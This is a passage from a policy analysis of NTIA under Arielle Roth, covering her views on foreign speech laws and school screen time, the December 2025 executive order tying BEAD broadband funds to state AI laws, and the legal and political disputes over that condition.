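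It might still make censorship more expensive. A government without China's engineers could not easily build its own Great Firewall, but it could buy network equipment with surveillance features built in. If the common standards left those features out, the government would have to pay more for them or do without. Satellites could also help people get around a shutdown, as Roth pointed out.

#### European speech laws

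Roth listed democratic countries' laws alongside Chinese censorship, criticizing the European Union's Digital Services Act, Britain's Online Safety Act and an Australian law that lets a regulator order platforms to remove content. She said that some of the most significant threats come from countries that claim to share American values.

These laws differ from Chinese censorship in important ways. The Chinese government blocks independent news and monitors private messages. The European act mainly requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and they must explain their decisions and let users appeal. Companies can also challenge fines in independent courts. Roth also listed Canadian laws that she said force American companies to subsidize local media, but that complaint is largely about trade.

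The best defense of Roth's list is that it describes the effects of these laws. A platform that risks a large fine for leaving a post up, and very little for taking it down, will probably remove some lawful posts. If separate rules for each country are too expensive, it may apply the strictest rule everywhere, including to Americans. This could happen even if European officials have good intentions. But Roth did not give an example of an American post removed for this reason. She referred to work by Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, and by members of Congress. Over-removal is a fair criticism of the European laws, but it does not put them in the same category as the Great Firewall. Grouping them with it may also make it harder to win European support against China at the ITU.

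A similar argument could apply to state AI laws, since an AI company might follow California's rules nationwide to avoid running a separate system for each state. Roth did not make that comparison in the speech.

### Children's screen time and AI safety

Roth is much more cautious about technology in schools. In December 2025 NTIA began examining whether federal policies and subsidies push schools to use more screens regardless of whether the screens help children learn. It said its job was "not to dictate education policy". Roth told Brookings that about 200 parents, teachers, experts and others joined a listening session. She said she had always been a little skeptical of the idea that broadband is the cornerstone of a modern education. She was particularly concerned about children in low-income districts, where she said schools rely more on digital lessons.

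Turner Lee said some children depend on their devices. She had visited an Arizona school where young children carried phones in case immigration authorities deported their parents during the school day, and a rural school where students used phones because they lacked computers. She also said children will need a device to use AI, and asked whether there would be exceptions. Roth called these hard questions and repeated her concern about inequality, but she did not say whether AI tools should count as excessive screen time.

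Roth wants evidence that a technology helps before children use more of it in school, but with AI she is more worried that the United States will fall behind. These views can be consistent, because a business can stop using an AI tool that does not work, while a child has little say over what a school buys. But the administration also wants more AI training in education, and Roth did not explain how schools should provide it while reducing screen time.

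Roth did not discuss severe AI risks or the safety of AI models in her remarks at Brookings, the Media Institute or the American Enterprise Institute. When an audience member at Brookings asked about cyber threats, she mentioned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications companies, and said the first priority should be American leadership in technology. NTIA requires applicants for the AI-native RAN grants to submit a security plan that covers their AI systems, but the plan is meant to protect mobile networks from attack.

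One likely reason is that CAISI, not NTIA, is responsible for testing advanced models. But NTIA's work on open models also raises safety questions. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and users can train the model to ignore its safeguards. In 2024, NTIA asked the public about the risks of open weights. At Brookings, the only current NTIA work on open models that Roth mentioned was getting more businesses to use them.

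## The December 2025 order on state AI laws and NTIA's response

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave NTIA a much larger role in AI policy than the Action Plan had. It directed NTIA to deny non-deployment funds to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous, and to write the rules for this by 11 March 2026. As of early December 2026, NTIA does not appear to have written the rules, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have published the list of laws they depend on.

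### How the order works

Section 4 of the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the Secretary of Commerce to review state AI laws and identify as onerous those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The secretary must consult four White House advisers. The order does not mention Roth at this stage, although it cites the statute that sets out NTIA's functions.

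Section 5 requires the secretary of commerce, acting through Roth, to issue a policy notice that makes states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". If Commerce listed one of New York's AI laws, for example, the state would keep the $287.2 million for its networks but lose access to the $377.4 million left after construction. The president decided to impose a condition, but NTIA has to work out how strict the law allows it to be. If its lawyers concluded that the BEAD statute permits very little, a weak notice would still comply with the order.

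It is unclear what a listed state could do to become eligible again. For other federal grants, the order suggests that a state could keep its law by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. The BEAD clause does not mention such an agreement, so a state might have to repeal its law unless NTIA offered one.

Trump argued for acting against state AI laws on three grounds: that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulate business beyond their borders. None of these is about broadband, but he asserted a connection and told NTIA to explain in its notice how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD networks, the AI applications that need fast connections, and the goal of universal coverage.

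The order's exceptions appear in section 8, which asks White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws, and they do not help states keep their broadband money. The draft must spare lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and rules on a state's own use of AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the child safety exception does not apply to section 5, which restricts funding. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, adds that some conservative commentators still expect agencies to leave child safety laws alone. He is less sure, because states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws.

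### Roth's statements and the missed deadline

Roth discussed the leftover money on 2 December 2025, after a draft of the order had leaked but nine days before Trump signed it. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Free State Foundation Luncheon* (2025), she estimated the savings at $21 billion and said NTIA had not decided how to use them. She wanted any spending to produce measurable value without duplicating or distorting private investment. She did not mention state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* (2025), she also said early that month that NTIA was assuming states would be able to spend their own savings. The order contradicted that assumption within days for states with listed laws.

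In early 2026 NTIA held listening sessions on how states might spend non-deployment funding, and participants discussed digital literacy, devices and affordability. On 6 March Roth announced that the guidance would be late. She said NTIA needed to review the comments so that it could spend the funds "as efficiently and responsibly as possible", according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The agency also wanted to hear again from state broadband officials, who were meeting in Washington the following week.

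In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had not published its list of onerous laws or announced the funding rules. The Federal Trade Commission had also missed its deadline to explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. NTIA cannot say which states are ineligible until Commerce identifies the laws, so Roth may not be responsible for all of the delay.

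Representative Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on a House communications subcommittee, asked Roth about the AI condition on 30 June. Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision", Roll Call reported. She would not "prejudge outcomes" before the review was complete, and promised the result would comply with the law. She did not say whether she thought withholding the money was a good idea, or name a state law she considered onerous.

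### The September 2026 notice

On 3 September, NTIA finally issued a policy notice that covered only construction. States can use some of the $21 billion to reach places that the first round missed. These include locations where a company defaulted on a different federal or state program, and locations that states wrongly removed because a provider had claimed to serve them, according to Route Fifty's *States can spend leftover BEAD funds to connect missed locations* (2026). Roth said the new round would "close the digital divide once and for all".

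NTIA left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) describes the new round's rules in detail and reports no AI condition. It notes that the later guidance will have to specify which states are ineligible because of their AI laws. So states with such laws can apparently join the new round. This is consistent with the order, which requires NTIA to withhold "non-deployment funds", because the new round pays for deployment.

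A day later, an NTIA spokesperson said this was the guidance Roth had promised Congress by the end of summer. The agency would issue the rest once it "has a better sense" of what the new round will cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

That could take a long time. Each state has 30 days to review its list of locations, 7 to publish it, 30 to receive challenges and 30 to decide them, a total of 97 days. NTIA then caps the state's funding based on the number of locations and the state's average cost per location in the first round. The state has 90 days to run the bidding, and NTIA has another 90 to approve the result.

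These steps add up to 277 days. If every state had received its list on 3 September, the process could have lasted until 7 June 2027. But the 277 days start only when a state receives its list, according to the consulting firm JSI's *NTIA Directs States to Conduct BEAD True-Up* (2026), and several state officials were still waiting for theirs the day after the announcement. In mid-October, with NTIA still waiting for new FCC maps, Roth said state officials had stressed "the importance of getting this right", Neenan reported. If the lists went out on 1 January 2027, the last approvals could come as late as 5 October. NTIA could issue its other guidance before then, because it will know roughly what the round will cost once it has set the caps, but on that schedule it might not set them until April.

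The new round will probably use less than half of the money. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that up to 1 million locations could be eligible and that reaching them could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. NTIA could then attach an AI condition to the remaining $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion. NTIA's own tentative count was lower, at about 477,000 locations. At the first round's average of $4,765 each, reaching them would cost about $2.3 billion and leave $18.7 billion.

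Costs may be higher than that average. The head of Minnesota's broadband office told Broadband Breakfast that component prices had risen since the first round, and that she had asked NTIA to let her use leftover funds to help companies that had already won grants. Jim Matheson, who leads an association of rural electric cooperatives, told Route Fifty that NTIA should match its funding to the real cost of building in the hardest places. If NTIA agreed to either request, it would have less money to withhold.

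### Whether NTIA has the power

No court has ruled on an AI condition, because NTIA has not written one. The most detailed legal analysis is *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (2026) by Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who advised the deputy commerce secretary under President Biden. McGrail argues that the states have the better reading of the BEAD statute.

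#### The BEAD statute

The government could argue that AI policy falls within the statute's broad tests for approval, which are the public interest and the purposes of the act. People who use AI services may want faster connections, so a state law that keeps those services off the market could reduce demand for the networks BEAD pays for.

Roth defended the net neutrality condition in a similar way, but state AI laws have a much weaker connection to broadband. A price cap reduces the income of the company building the network, while a law requiring AI developers to publish their safety plans does not apply to that company and is unlikely to stop a rural household from buying internet service. Bullock calls the administration's link between AI laws and broadband "a hard argument to take seriously".

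McGrail also relies on the statute's wording, which requires NTIA to judge "the use of funds proposed". This suggests that NTIA should look at what a state wants to buy and not at the state's other laws. The permitted uses include networks, maps and devices. McGrail argues that if NTIA could consider anything that affects demand for broadband, it could also withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency. The government's best answer would be to penalize only laws that it can show reduce broadband use, but there are probably very few of those.

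McGrail adds that NTIA would override Congress's formula for dividing the money if it denied a state its share over AI policy. The government could reply that the clause on redistributing unused money also covers states that fail to win approval, so Congress must have expected some to lose money. That is fair, but it does not show that a state's AI laws are a valid reason to refuse approval.

States have another argument now that NTIA has approved all 56 final proposals, because under the statute that approval releases the rest of a state's allocation. NTIA could answer that it approved only the construction plans and had withdrawn its approval of other spending in June 2025.

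#### Clear notice

The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants "unambiguously", so that states know what they are agreeing to. The BEAD statute does not mention AI. The government could argue that states will see the condition in the policy notice before they decide whether to take the remaining money. McGrail answers that the condition must come from the statute itself or from rules the statute clearly authorizes, and that a notice cannot create that authority.

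He makes a related argument from the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The government could object that courts have mostly applied this doctrine to regulation, whereas a state can turn down a grant. The states' argument from it is therefore less certain than their argument from the rule on clear conditions.

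#### Relatedness and coercion

Grant conditions must also relate to the purpose of the program. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, told Broadband Breakfast that the most interesting legal question would be how NTIA explains this connection. McGrail thinks the answer will depend on how the dispute over the statute is resolved. A judge who accepts that AI laws threaten BEAD's purposes will probably also find that the condition relates to broadband.

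The government has a stronger case on coercion. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a threat to withhold Medicaid money worth more than 10 percent of a state's budget. McGrail calculates that even the states with the most to lose from the BEAD condition would face a one-time loss of only about 2 to 3 percent of a year's spending. West Virginia would lose about $570 million, or 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. Bullock considers the coercion argument at least plausible, but it is weak given these numbers.

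#### Getting a court to decide

The BEAD statute's strict limits on lawsuits may be the biggest obstacle for the states. States could argue that those limits do not protect a decision outside NTIA's powers, but McGrail warns that the Supreme Court has recently described this route as narrow. Constitutional claims have a better chance of being heard, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring them.

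In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation's attempt to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority, violated the Constitution's limits on grant conditions, and acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted BEAD from that act, so states challenging NTIA probably could not rely on the third argument.

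Even a state that expected to win might prefer to avoid the dispute. Bullock notes that the prospect of losing the money for years could be enough to discourage some states from passing AI laws.

### Who wants the money released

Opposition to withholding the money began before Trump signed the order. On 9 December 2025, 164 state legislators from 28 states urged Commerce to release it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds* (2025). About 20 were Republicans. A week later, 14 US senators, six of them Republicans, asked Roth to preserve states' access to the funds. Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Luján, the New Mexico Democrat who had questioned Roth about BEAD's requirements, led the letter. Republicans Capito of West Virginia and Roger Wicker of Mississippi did not sign, but both said they wanted their states to keep their full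 allocations.

In March, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) reminded Roth that Congress had intended BEAD money for a broad range of uses. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that Fischer and two other Republican senators wrote separately to ask for another construction round. Fischer thanked NTIA for the September notice but still wanted money for other purposes, such as internet-connected farm equipment. Later that month, Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana joined four colleagues in pressing for the remaining guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

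These Republicans want their states to get the money, but they do not necessarily support state AI laws. A senator could oppose the BEAD condition and still want Congress to preempt those laws. Matsui objects to the condition itself. She told Roth that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", and she co-sponsors a bill to repeal the order.

A single national standard also has some Democratic support. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed his state's law against algorithmic discrimination but later backed broad federal preemption, partly to get rid of that law, according to Bullock. The main argument for a national standard is that a small company may struggle to follow different rules in every state. That is a reason for Congress to pass one, but the BEAD condition would not create a common rule, because states that refused the money could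 keep their laws.

From the administration's point of view, the condition would also put the most pressure on the wrong states. Bullock cites two conservative writers, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed that small rural states need BEAD money while California and New York can afford to refuse it. The amounts left after construction support their point. California has about $440 million left, less than West Virginia, although California's population is more than 20 times as large.

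### State laws and federal bills since the order

States have continued to pass AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), a June Associated Press report, found that legislators had moved from broad bills to narrower ones on subjects such as children's use of chatbots and AI in employment. The threat to broadband money may have contributed little to this shift, since governors had already blocked several broader bills as too hard on the industry.

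California, New York and Illinois now have laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Together the three states have slightly less than $1 billion in non-deployment funds, about 5 percent of the national total. Bullock thought in December 2025 that Commerce would probably list such laws, though he was less certain than before because Trump had removed the leaked draft's criticism of California's law.

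Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which carry on personal conversations with users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) that many of the rules protect minors or deal with users in crisis. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the twelve, so Commerce would anger some Republican states if it put these laws on its list. Both of Idaho's senators and Fischer of Nebraska signed the December letter to Roth. In December 2026, a technology trade association still found bipartisan interest in state AI regulation, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

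The White House has also pressured states directly. Axios reported in April that officials were calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the White House disliked. This approach does not depend on NTIA or on a court's reading of the BEAD statute, but it works one bill at a time.

Only Congress can clearly settle the matter nationally. In March 2026 the White House sent it a four-page proposal for a national AI framework that would preempt state laws. Axios described the proposal as closer to a list of priorities than a detailed plan, and expected Republicans to have trouble fitting all of it into one bipartisan bill. House Republicans said in April that they would turn to AI after working on data privacy. Levy reported that by June Congress had stalled. Any preemption bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as will Matsui's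 bill to repeal the order.
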